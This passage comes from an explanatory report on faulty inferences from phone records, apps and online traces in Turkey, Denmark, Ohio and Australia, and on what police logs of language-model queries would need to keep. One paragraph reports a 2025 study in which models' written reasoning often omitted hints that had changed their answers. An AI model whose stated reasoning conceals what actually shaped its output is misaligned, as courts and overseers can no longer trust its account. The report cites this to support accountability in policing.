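A written label may also last longer than a score. When Chicago closed its programme, the inspector general recommended that police delete the scores from their databases and stop outside agencies from seeing them, even in e-mail updates. Staff can usually find and delete a score because it sits in a known field. A sentence such as "probably a money mule" is harder to remove once officers have reworded it in several reports, and another model may later treat those reports as separate evidence against the same person. To correct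 a wrong label, police would need to know which reports had repeated it.

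## Wrong inferences from phone records, app lists and online traces

When one process labels thousands of people, a single fault can put many of them under suspicion. Authorities in Turkey, Denmark, the United States and Australia have accused people based on faulty conclusions from records. None of the four systems is known to have used a language model, but their failures are useful evidence because experts, courts and public inquiries later established much of what went wrong and what was needed to correct it.

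### Turkey: a messaging app as proof of terrorism

On 15 July 2016, part of Turkey's army attempted a coup in which more than 250 people died. The government blamed followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen and tried to identify them by their use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Turkey's intelligence agency, MİT, had obtained the data from the app's server earlier that year. According to Statewatch, more than 90,000 people were purged or arrested for allegedly using ByLock.

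In these cases, investigators concluded from connection records that a person had used ByLock, and courts then concluded from that use that the person belonged to a terrorist organisation.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) sets out how the authorities built their list of ByLock users. MİT identified nine internet addresses that ByLock's server used. Investigators searched phone and internet companies' records for connections from Turkey to those addresses, then matched the connections to subscribers. A March 2017 version of the list covered 129,862 users.

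A connection record shows that a device contacted an address, but not which app made the contact or whether the owner knew about it. An app called Mor Beyin ("Purple Brain") connected phones to ByLock's server in the background, so their owners could look like ByLock users in the phone company's records.

According to *Turkey overthrow attempt coup bylock app*, some of the accused helped to uncover the fault by sending their phones and connection records to Tuncay Beşikçi, a digital forensics expert. He found that other apps, including one that showed the direction of Mecca and one that showed prayer times, had also redirected phones to ByLock. He and others persuaded prosecutors in Ankara to set up a technical team. In December 2017 the authorities took 11,480 people off the list.

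DW's *Turkey to review over 10,000 arrested coup suspects* (2017) reports that almost half of the 23,000 people arrested partly over ByLock were to have their cases reviewed, and that about 1,000 could soon go free. Emre İper, who worked for the newspaper Cumhuriyet, was one of the first to leave prison. He had spent 267 days there, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Istanbul court releases daily Cumhuriyet staff member İper in ByLock case*.

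Correcting the list did not help people who had used the app. One of them was Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a former teacher whom a court sentenced to six years and three months in 2017. Turkish judges also cited his account at a particular bank and his membership of a trade union and an association, but his use of ByLock was the decisive evidence. The European Court of Human Rights did not find enough grounds to dispute that he had used it, since his phone records matched the server data, but it objected to what the Turkish courts had concluded from that use.

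MİT argued that only Gülen's followers used ByLock. It cited features such as automatic message deletion and the need to exchange user codes before making contact, and reported that almost all the decrypted messages concerned the organisation. But anyone could download the app from public sites for about two years, and people installed it more than 100,000 times from Google Play alone. Experts whose report Yalçınkaya submitted found similar features in Snapchat, Telegram and Line. Even if MİT had described the archive correctly, its description would not show what a particular user had written.

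The Ankara appeal court asked police for the content of Yalçınkaya's messages and details of his contacts, but ruled before receiving them. Turkey's Court of Cassation held that this had not affected the outcome.

In September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by 11 votes to 6, that Turkey had breached the ban on punishment without law because its courts had treated the use of ByLock as almost automatic proof of an offence that requires intent. The judges also found, by 16 votes to 1, that the trial had been unfair (European Court of Human Rights, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences*, 2023).

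### What the Strasbourg court required

Yalçınkaya had received every ByLock report that the Turkish courts relied on, but not the server data behind them. He wanted an independent expert to examine that data. The government replied in Strasbourg that the data covered more than 100,000 users, that each person's information was spread across several tables, and that handing over all the data would intrude on other people's privacy.

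The European Court of Human Rights accepted that there could be good reasons to withhold the archive. It held that defendants have no right to everything in a large body of electronic data, but that prosecutors cannot limit disclosure to what they consider relevant. Yalçınkaya still had an interest in the data even though he had the reports, because the data had triggered the case against him and might have contained something that helped him.

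If the Turkish courts withheld the data from him, they had to compensate for the disadvantage by explaining the refusal so that he could argue against it, answering his request for an independent examination, and letting him comment on his own decrypted messages. Because he could not test the evidence himself, they also had to give it "the most searching scrutiny". The Strasbourg judges found that the Turkish courts had fallen short on each of these points.

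His doubts about the data were reasonable. MİT had kept it for many months before passing it to prosecutors in December 2016. The authorities then recorded a hash value, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, but it could not be used to detect changes made before the handover. The Strasbourg judges saw no sign that MİT had acted in bad faith, but no Turkish court had examined how the agency had kept the data intact during those months.

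After the ruling, a court in Kayseri retried Yalçınkaya in September 2024 and convicted him again, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish court again convicts teacher of terrorism* (2024). Turkish Minute (2024) reports that he received the same sentence as in 2017.

Other Turkish judges have responded better. In *H46-41 Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2025), the Council of Europe committee that supervises compliance with European Court of Human Rights rulings welcomed examples of courts, particularly the Court of Cassation, that had properly established a defendant's conduct and intent. But it also asked Turkey to consider measures that would keep the European Court from having to find the same violation repeatedly.

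The European Court of Human Rights has continued to find violations in ByLock cases. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Evidence to Assumption* describes a 2025 judgment covering 239 people, followed by others covering more than 2,400. MLSA's *ECHR finds rights violations in 2,440 ByLock cases* reported that the court expected to resolve over 4,000 similar cases soon. In May 2026 the court's Grand Chamber again found punishment without law in *Yasak v. Türkiye*, a case about a conviction for membership of the same organisation, according to its *Grand Chamber judgement concerning Türkiye* (2026). By late September three more rulings had covered another 947 applicants. A member of parliament responded by calling for a law allowing new trials for people convicted over ByLock, as Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026) reports.

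### Denmark: call records with missing rows

Danish police used phone companies' records to show who had called whom and which mast a phone had used. From 2010, a police unit called the Telecenter converted these records into a uniform format before sending them to investigators. *The use of historical call data records as evidence* (Lentz and Sunde, 2021) explains how the conversion went wrong.

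The software had a timer, set for example to one hour, to limit how long investigators waited for their data. When the time ran out, the system sent the file without checking whether the conversion had finished, so investigators sometimes received files with missing rows and no warning.

Suppose a man accused of a burglary says he made a call at nine from his home across town. If the call is missing from the phone records, they do not support his alibi, and a prosecutor may suggest that he lied. Kristian Mølgaard, who chaired Denmark's society of defence lawyers, warned in The Local's *Danish police data error may have caused wrong convictions* (2019) that a missing location could be crucial.

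The conversion also moved some masts on the map, usually by about 220 metres. Lentz and Sunde think this would rarely have changed a case, because mast data is imprecise anyway. A phone may connect to a distant mast if that mast is across water or the nearest one is busy.

Some of the phone companies' original records were also wrong, because the companies had moved masts without updating their recorded positions. When the newspaper Politiken compared the masts' registered addresses with their coordinates, it found one mast whose address and coordinates were more than 100 kilometres apart. According to Privacy International's *Flaws in geolocation data collection jeopardise criminal proceedings in Denmark*, the police software also linked phones to several masts at once, sometimes hundreds of kilometres apart.

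In March 2019 the police identified and corrected the fault that dropped rows, but the public did not hear of it until June. Reviews by the authorities and the consultancy Deloitte then found more problems. Between 2011 and 2019 the phone companies had supplied data in 100 formats, with 30 ways of writing a date, and the Telecenter had assigned one person to update the software. Before 2018, investigators presumed that the converted files were complete, so they generally did not check them. Comparing the number of rows before and after conversion would have revealed the loss.

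In August 2019 the Director of Public Prosecutions barred prosecutors for two months from using phone data in trials and detention hearings. EDRi points out that police could still use it in their investigations. That exception resembles a lead-only rule, and it meant people could still be searched and questioned on the basis of the same faulty data.

The authorities also began to review about 10,700 cases, and Privacy International reports that 32 prisoners went free during the review. *Flaws in Cellphone Evidence Prompt Review of 10,000 Verdicts in Denmark* reported at the time that it was unclear whether faulty data had decided any verdict. By February 2020 the reviewers had examined 213 convictions. They initially thought phone data might have influenced 38 of them, but found no relevant errors in that data and no reason to reopen any of the 38. These early results are reassuring, but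 prosecutors were reviewing their own side's cases and had more than 7,000 convictions left to examine.

Danish prosecutors who use phone data must now give the court the original records as well as the converted ones, a report on how police checked them, and a general note by Deloitte on the data's weaknesses. A defence lawyer can therefore count the rows in both sets of records to check whether any were lost in conversion. In 2021 Denmark's data protection authority criticised the National Police for breaking the rules on police data, according to JURIST's *Denmark data protection agency orders police to delete problematic personal data* (2021).

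### Cybercheck: a location nobody could trace

The company Global Intelligence claimed that its product Cybercheck could place suspects near crime scenes by analysing traces they had left online. Its founder, Adam Mosher, testified in a murder trial in Summit County, Ohio, in November 2022 that the system had run about 1,900 searches for suspects' past locations since January 2021, according to WIRED.

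The technical fault in this case is still unknown, because outsiders could not see how the system reached its conclusions. Mosher testified that Cybercheck did not need to show its work, because it used only public information. He said a skilled investigator given one of its reports would "come up with the exact same results". That claim is easy to test if a report lists the pages and records the system used. Without that list, an investigator who finds nothing cannot tell whether the system was wrong or used sources the investigator missed.

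There was also reason to doubt that the information was public, because people usually can't look up whether a phone connected to a particular Wi-Fi network. When WIRED raised this with the company, an employee did not address it, but said that analysts manually replicated the findings and that prosecutions went ahead only on evidence that agencies had gathered and verified.

Prosecutors nevertheless took Cybercheck's findings to court, and defence lawyers asked how the system worked. In the case of Javion Rankin, accused of a 2021 killing in Akron, Mosher withheld the source code. The judge excluded the evidence and Rankin went free, according to *Cybercheck* and a longer account, both in the AI Incident Database. The ruling prevented prosecutors from relying on findings whose basis the defence could not examine, but it did not establish that the findings were false. Around the end of 2022,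 Summit County prosecutors withdrew Cybercheck evidence from four murder cases after defence lawyers challenged its reliability.

Some of Cybercheck's results also failed outside court. In 2022 Mississippi investigators used it to look for a missing child, found that its information was false and located the child by ordinary methods.

New York State Police cited Cybercheck in a 2023 criminal complaint that charged Edward Holley with murdering Megan McDonald twenty years earlier. For *News 12 uncovers 'questionable' AI evidence used by state police*, Gomez (2024) obtained messages showing that a police investigator and Mosher knew prosecutors had concerns about the evidence. The article reported in June 2024 that prosecutors might not be able to use it in court. Cybercheck had supposedly tracked a suspect's phone to several places connected with the crime, but it is hard to think of a public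 source that would still hold such a record after two decades.

Cybercheck shows that a defence request can be effective if a judge is willing to enforce it. The lawyers did not have to find a bug or prove that the location was wrong. But only defendants who know that police used the system can make such a request.

### Australia: a year's wages spread evenly

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government told people that they had been overpaid benefits and had to repay the excess. Most of them were not suspects in a criminal case. The scheme compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income recipients had declared each fortnight. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights under review, as the extract reproduced by Self-Employed Australia describes.

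This example uses simplified benefit rates. A student works full time for ten fortnights and earns A$13,000. She then starts her course and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the remaining sixteen fortnights of the tax year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight, but she earns nothing while claiming it and truthfully declares no income. Her employer keeps her on its books and so lists her as employed for the whole year.

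- Averaged income: 13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: (500 − 100) × 0.5 = A$200 a fortnight
- False debt: 200 × 16 = A$3,200

The employer's total is correct. The debt appears because the calculation moves wages from fortnights when she worked to fortnights when she didn't. If the employer had listed only the ten fortnights she worked, the same method would have produced no debt.

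Another student might have earned A$500 every fortnight of the year and hidden it. She would owe A$3,200, but her annual record would be identical to the first student's. No analysis of the annual figure alone could distinguish the two. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that this was the central legal objection to the scheme, because the government had to be satisfied that a person was overpaid in a particular fortnight.

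Recipients had to disprove the debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people searching for payslips and bank statements from years earlier, although the department could have demanded those documents itself. A recipient who had moved house or whose employer had closed might have been unable to respond. People who did not respond could receive a debt based on their averaged income.

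People who knew the method could see the flaw. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about it in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that". In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of 'income averaging' lacked basic common sense*, he notes that students were especially likely to receive false debts because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

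The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the government continued the scheme even though it had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. The following year it settled a class action and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, whether or not the person had managed to find old payslips.

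### What it took to expose the errors

In each case, progress depended on somebody looking behind the conclusion, or insisting on the right to do so.

| Case | What outsiders or reviewers needed | Who held it | When a correction came |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByLock redirects | Connection records and phones | Phone companies and the accused | A year after MİT sent prosecutors its first list |
| Danish phone data | The original records | Police and phone companies | Nine years after the conversions began |
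| Cybercheck | The code and sources | Global Intelligence | About two years after the searches Mosher described began |
| Robodebt | The averaging rule and old payslips | The government, employers and recipients | Three years after heavy public criticism |

The table can include only failures that came to light, as with the known wrongful arrests after face matches, so it probably understates how long an error can last.

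The organisation that had made a mistake often held the material that could expose it, as in the Horizon cases in Britain. ByLock was a partial exception because the accused had their own phones, which helped them show that a phone had never run the app. Their own phones could not help Yalçınkaya dispute MİT's claims about everyone else who used it.

Exposing an error was also a separate step from remedying it. Danish police could correct their software, but reviewers still had to work out case by case whether a bad file had affected the outcome. Australia's averaging rule affected every debt in the same way, so the government could cancel them together once it accepted the error. The ByLock convictions have been hardest to undo because courts, rather than software, inferred from people's use of the app that they belonged to a terrorist group.

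### Would a language model's errors be easier to find?

A language model could make raw data more useful to the defence. Turkey's government argued that the ByLock tables were unintelligible without special software. A lawyer could now have a capable model write a program to join such tables or recognise thirty ways of writing a date, work that once needed a specialist. She could then check the results by hand against a few rows of the raw data.

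A model could also help courts examine what ByLock users wrote, which the Turkish courts neglected to do. If police had 400 messages from one user, the model could sort them by subject and point to those about family or work. A judge could read the cited messages in an afternoon and consider whether any suggested a crime, whereas Cybercheck's reports gave readers no such way to check the findings against the evidence.

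These benefits come from using a model to examine records, but the model's own inferences are harder to examine than the faults in these four cases. Anyone can work through the averaging rule by hand, and counting rows reveals an incomplete Danish file. A language model has no such rule to inspect, and its answers can change with the detective's wording. An expert who finds one false inference may therefore learn little about which other defendants the same model's errors have harmed.

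A model can also make a gap in the data less noticeable. A detective looking at a Danish spreadsheet might have wondered why a suspect who usually made many calls had made none after eight. A model summarising the same file could write that "the suspect's phone was inactive during the burglary", treating missing data as evidence of inactivity. That sentence would match the file, so a detective would need the phone company's original records to find the missing call.

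The reasoning in *Yalçınkaya* suggests how a European court might treat such a summary. Yalçınkaya had every report and still had a legitimate interest in the data behind them. By the same logic, a defendant who receives a model's summary should keep the right to seek the records it drew on, or at least a reasoned explanation of why he cannot have them. The court also held that fairness standards should be neither stricter nor more lenient for electronic evidence, so prosecutors could not expect an exception because the analysis was new or complex.

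Reviewers would also have to find the affected cases. When Norway's Director of Public Prosecutions ordered police to identify every case that had used Danish phone data, the districts struggled because they had no adequate registers and could search their files only in limited ways. Sentences pasted from a model's answer would be harder to find, because they are not a recognisable kind of evidence like phone data from a single country.

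## What must be logged so that an output can be examined later

In *In re Weber* (2024), a case in Saratoga County Surrogate's Court, New York, an expert witness had checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it, say which sources it had used or explain how it worked. The beneficiary of a family trust argued that the trustee should have sold the trust's house in the Bahamas years earlier, and his expert, Charles Ranson, calculated what the money would have earned in an investment fund. The judge typed one financial question into Copilot on three court computers and got three different answers.

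The judge asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. On different computers, it returned $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. These answers differed by at most about 0.3 per cent, but the judge thought that any variation called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence. The judge had already rejected Ranson's calculations for other reasons, including a start date more than three years too early. The judge also ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that there should first be a hearing on whether the method is generally accepted in its field.

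In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, Goldman sees no need for a special rule on disclosing AI use, because an expert who uses a spreadsheet probably has to disclose that too. By this standard, Ranson's lost prompt was a worse fault than Copilot's varying answers, because the other side could have used the prompt to check whether Ranson had told Copilot to include tax and the fund's fees.

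An audit log is a protected record of who queried a system, what they asked, which data and model version the system used, and what it answered.

### Why the same question can get different answers

Some of the variation in a language model's output is deliberate. The model writes one token at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software usually draws one at random, favouring the more likely ones. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that these draws are repeatable in principle, because computers generate them from a starting number called a seed. If the seed, model, input and computing conditions stay the same, the model produces the same text.

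Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw of each token, but the text can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending an open-weight Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

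The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

- Largest number first: 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
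- Smallest numbers first: 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which numbers are added, which changes how they are rounded. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. A detective's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was, and also on the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found slightly different instability on two types of processor, and signs that using more processors increases it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that many people who test models still assume that the same prompt will always produce the same text at temperature zero.

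Engineers can make the software do the additions in the same order every time. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the software took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for another version. A police force that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could accept that delay, but one that uses an outside supplier usually cannot control how the supplier batches requests.

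Bigger changes can happen between the investigation and the trial. The supplier may update or retire the model. Police may add a seventh phone to the archive or correct a translation, and the same question may then retrieve different messages. Software that plans its own searches can also magnify a small difference. If the model searches for "tools" in one run and "tools or crowbar" in the next, it will read different messages before it answers.

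An accurately logged output may still be impossible to reproduce later, so the log has to keep the original answer and identify both the records it was based on and the settings needed for a rerun.

### One log entry

In the burglary case, the detective's second question led the model to name the man who had written about tools. The log entry below adds some invented details. The break-in took place on Thursday 12 March, the man sent his message about tools two days earlier, and he had mentioned his leaking boiler on 20 February.

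| Field | Entry | Challenge it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| User and legal authority | Detective Mills; warrant for messages about the break-in | The question went beyond the warrant |
| Prompt | "They used a crowbar. Who planned the break-in?" | The wording led the model towards anyone who mentioned tools |
| Hidden instructions | The supplier's full text, including "identify suspicious activity" | The instructions slanted the answer |
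| Model version and settings | Exact version, temperature and seed | Nobody had tested this version, or a rerun gives a different answer |
| Data searched | Text messages from six phones, 1 to 15 March, with a hash of the archive | The software misread or lost some messages |
| Data excluded | Voice notes and all messages before 1 March | The search could not have found the message about the boiler |
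| Records retrieved | 40 messages, with row numbers and ranking | The model read the message about tools without the rest of the conversation |
| Outputs | The full answer, linked to the first (the former employee) and the third (no plan) | Somebody else may be guilty, and the model contradicted itself |
| Human checks and edits | Mills opened row 42 for nine seconds, then deleted the word "possibly" | The detective overstated what the model had written |
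| Time and hash | 18 March, 14:06, with the entry's own hash | Somebody changed the entry later |

The field for excluded data would help this man most. His lawyer could read all 40 retrieved messages without finding any mention of the boiler, because the detective's date filter had removed it before the search began. If the log listed only the data the tool had searched, she would have to work out what was missing.

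The software should log each answer before displaying it. Otherwise a detective could close the window on an unhelpful answer and leave no trace of it. If the supplier regards its hidden instructions as a trade secret, the log can hold a sealed copy for a judge to open in a dispute.

The hashes, or digital fingerprints, protect the log itself. Software can link the entries by including each hash in the calculation of the next:

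Hash of entry 2 = H(entry 2 + hash of entry 1)

Here H is the hashing method. If someone deletes the former employee's name from entry 1, that entry's hash no longer matches, and neither do any of the later hashes. Anyone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the force should send the latest hash each day to an outside body, such as a court or a time-stamping service. The hash would reveal nothing about the case.

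Hashing cannot reveal changes made before the first hash, which was the weakness in Turkey's ByLock data. It also cannot reveal a question that a detective typed into a chatbot on a personal phone.

### What a complete log cannot prove

The log entry proves that the model named the man at 14:06 on 18 March, but not that he planned the burglary. Repeatable answers would not prove it either, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Copilot's three figures in *Weber* could have matched and still been wrong. The log also does not identify relevant messages that the search missed, and finding those requires sampling.

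Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a court might treat this text as the explanation for the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested such reasoning by giving models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that written reasoning can leave out what changed the answer. In the burglary case, the word "crowbar" may have influenced the answer in the same way, even if the model's reasoning mentions only the message about tools.

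The log should still include any written reasoning, because it may contain claims that the defence can check. A better way to find out what influenced the model is to change one thing and ask again. An expert with access to the same version of the model could remove the crowbar from the prompt, or add the messages from February, and run each prompt 100 times. If the model named the man 95 times with the crowbar and 10 times without it, the detective's wording was largely responsible for the answer. This test needs the old version, so police contracts could require suppliers to keep it until the trial and any appeal are over.

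### Draft One's unsaved drafts

In July 2025 EFF, a US digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One, Axon's report-writing software. The software did not save its first draft or any later version, so the draft was gone once an officer had pasted the text into another system and closed the browser tab. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

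Another Axon manager compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody requires officers to save every version of a report they type. EFF replied that a typed report is one person's work, whereas a Draft One report combines the software's account with the officer's. EFF's argument is stronger. Suppose a report states that a man "made a threatening gesture". Draft One works from audio, which doesn't capture gestures, so a court would want to know whether the officer added the phrase or the software inferred it. The first draft would usually show which. With that draft, the Arizona commissioner who received a Draft One report would also have known more about how much AI had contributed.

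Axon has since added a way to keep the original draft. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the option is off by default and available only to US agencies. The software still does not save the officer's edited versions. It also does not store the notes an officer types or dictates before the software writes the draft, although the audit trail shows that the officer supplied some. If the officer claimed in those notes that the man seemed drunk, the draft could repeat the claim with no sign of where it came from.

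The audit trail also shows the user, the recordings, the type of incident and whether police made an arrest. If the force has blocked Draft One for certain incidents, a supervisor can use the trail to see when an officer changed the incident type to get around the block.

A log also has to be searchable. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because each one carried a disclosure that staff could search for.

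### State laws on AI-written reports

California's SB 524, codified as *Penal Code section 13663*, requires police to keep the first draft of any report written wholly or partly with AI for as long as they keep the report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage it drew on. The report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to verify the facts. The bill originally required police to keep every draft. According to a California Legislature analysis (2025), amendments narrowed the audit trail and limited some provisions to official reports or first drafts.

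The law does not mention prompts, settings or model versions, and it covers only software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It does not cover a detective's questions to a model about seized messages, apparently even if the answers end up in a report.

Utah's law covers more kinds of record. Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to any "police report or other law enforcement record" written at least partly with generative AI. The record must include a disclaimer and a certification that its author has checked it for accuracy. A detective's note containing a model's answer could therefore qualify, but the law does not require police to keep the prompt or the original answer. A follow-up bill, Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required agencies to publish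 their AI policies and say which safeguard settings they used. It passed the Senate by 28 votes to 0, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) lists no House vote in favour.

### European rules on logging

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which governs how police and prosecutors handle personal data, comes closer to covering leads because its logging duties apply whether or not anything reaches a court. Article 25 requires automated systems to log the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the time, the justification and, as far as possible, who was responsible.

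However, the directive does not require police to keep the question or the answer. A log of the burglary query might therefore contain only Mills's name, the time, the inquiry's reference number and a note that she consulted the archive. It is also unclear what counts as consulting a record when software searches 100,000 messages and passes 40 of them to the model.

Britain adopted similar rules in the Data Protection Act 2018. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the duty to record why somebody consulted or disclosed the data. The government argued that an officer misusing a system was unlikely to enter the real reason, and that the change would save police time. A prompt to a language model often shows the user's purpose better than a written justification would, but British law does not specifically require prompts to be logged.

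The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. These systems include those that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence or to profile people during an investigation. They will have to record events automatically, and both the supplier and the police force will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short, since many serious cases take longer to reach trial.

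Remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, is the only use for which the Act lists in detail what a log must contain. Logs of other high-risk systems must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but it is unclear whether this requires recording every prompt and answer.

A system that only performs a preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk rules, but not if it profiles people. A tool that translates the messages on six phones might therefore be exempt, but one that assesses which of the phones' owners is a likely burglar probably would not be. The Act also entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, although other laws can restrict this right. A decision to examine somebody's messages more closely may not be serious enough to qualify.

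Financial intelligence units are the national bodies that receive banks' suspicious activity reports. The Act's introductory text says that systems these units use for administrative analysis under money-laundering law should not count as high-risk police systems. A model could therefore link a customer to a laundering network, and prompt a police investigation, without any of these logging duties applying. In the United States, banks must keep the documents supporting a suspicious activity report for five years, but the rule was not written with a model's prompts and rejected drafts in mind.

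The table shows what each law would require if Mills's query produced a lead and nothing else.

| Law | Does it reach the query? | What it would preserve |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 524 | No | Nothing |
| Utah's 2025 law | Only if generated text goes into a written record | A disclaimer and a certificate |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive | Yes, as consultation of personal data | Who, when and why |
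| UK Data Protection Act, as amended | Yes, for the same reason | Who and when |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Only if the system is high-risk | Automatic logs, for at least six months |

None of them clearly requires police to keep the prompt, the retrieved messages and all three answers. Criminal disclosure rules may require it in a particular case, but someone must first recognise that the material is relevant, and the software may have deleted it by then.

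### The costs of keeping everything

Storage is the weakest objection to keeping full logs. If each log entry includes a full copy of 200,000 tokens of messages, it takes up roughly one megabyte. A detective who asked 50 questions a day for 250 days would then produce 12.5 gigabytes a year. A hundred such detectives would produce 1.25 terabytes, which is less than police took from the phones of the cash-machine gang.

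Privacy is a more serious problem, because those copies would contain the messages of friends and relatives who have nothing to do with the crime. The log could instead store row numbers and a hash of each message, and leave the text in the original archive. Police would then have to keep the archived rows for as long as the log, because the row numbers are useless without them. The entry would still connect the former employee's name with a burglary. The Law Enforcement Directive allows the logs it requires to be used only for purposes such as checking that processing was lawful, keeping data secure and conducting criminal proceedings. Police should apply a similar limit here and keep the log out of the archives that models search, so that an abandoned guess does not become new evidence against him.

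A complete log is also an attractive target for criminals because it shows whom the police suspect and what they have failed to find. Keeping the log on a separate system and recording everyone who opens it would each reduce the risk. Axon's audit trail already records when somebody downloads or deletes a saved draft.

Detectives may also be reluctant to explore ideas when their questions are logged. Mills might want to ask whether the shop's owner staged the break-in, but worry that a defence lawyer will later present the question as a serious theory. If she doesn't ask, the log will have discouraged her from considering other suspects. Or she might ask on her own phone, where the force keeps no record.

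Police could reduce this worry by letting detectives mark a question as exploratory. The entry would still be logged and subject to disclosure, but the mark would help a judge to see the question as part of ordinary detective work. Letting detectives switch off logging for early ideas would be far riskier. In the burglary case, the detective would probably have called the first question exploratory, so the model's answer naming the former employee could have gone unlogged.
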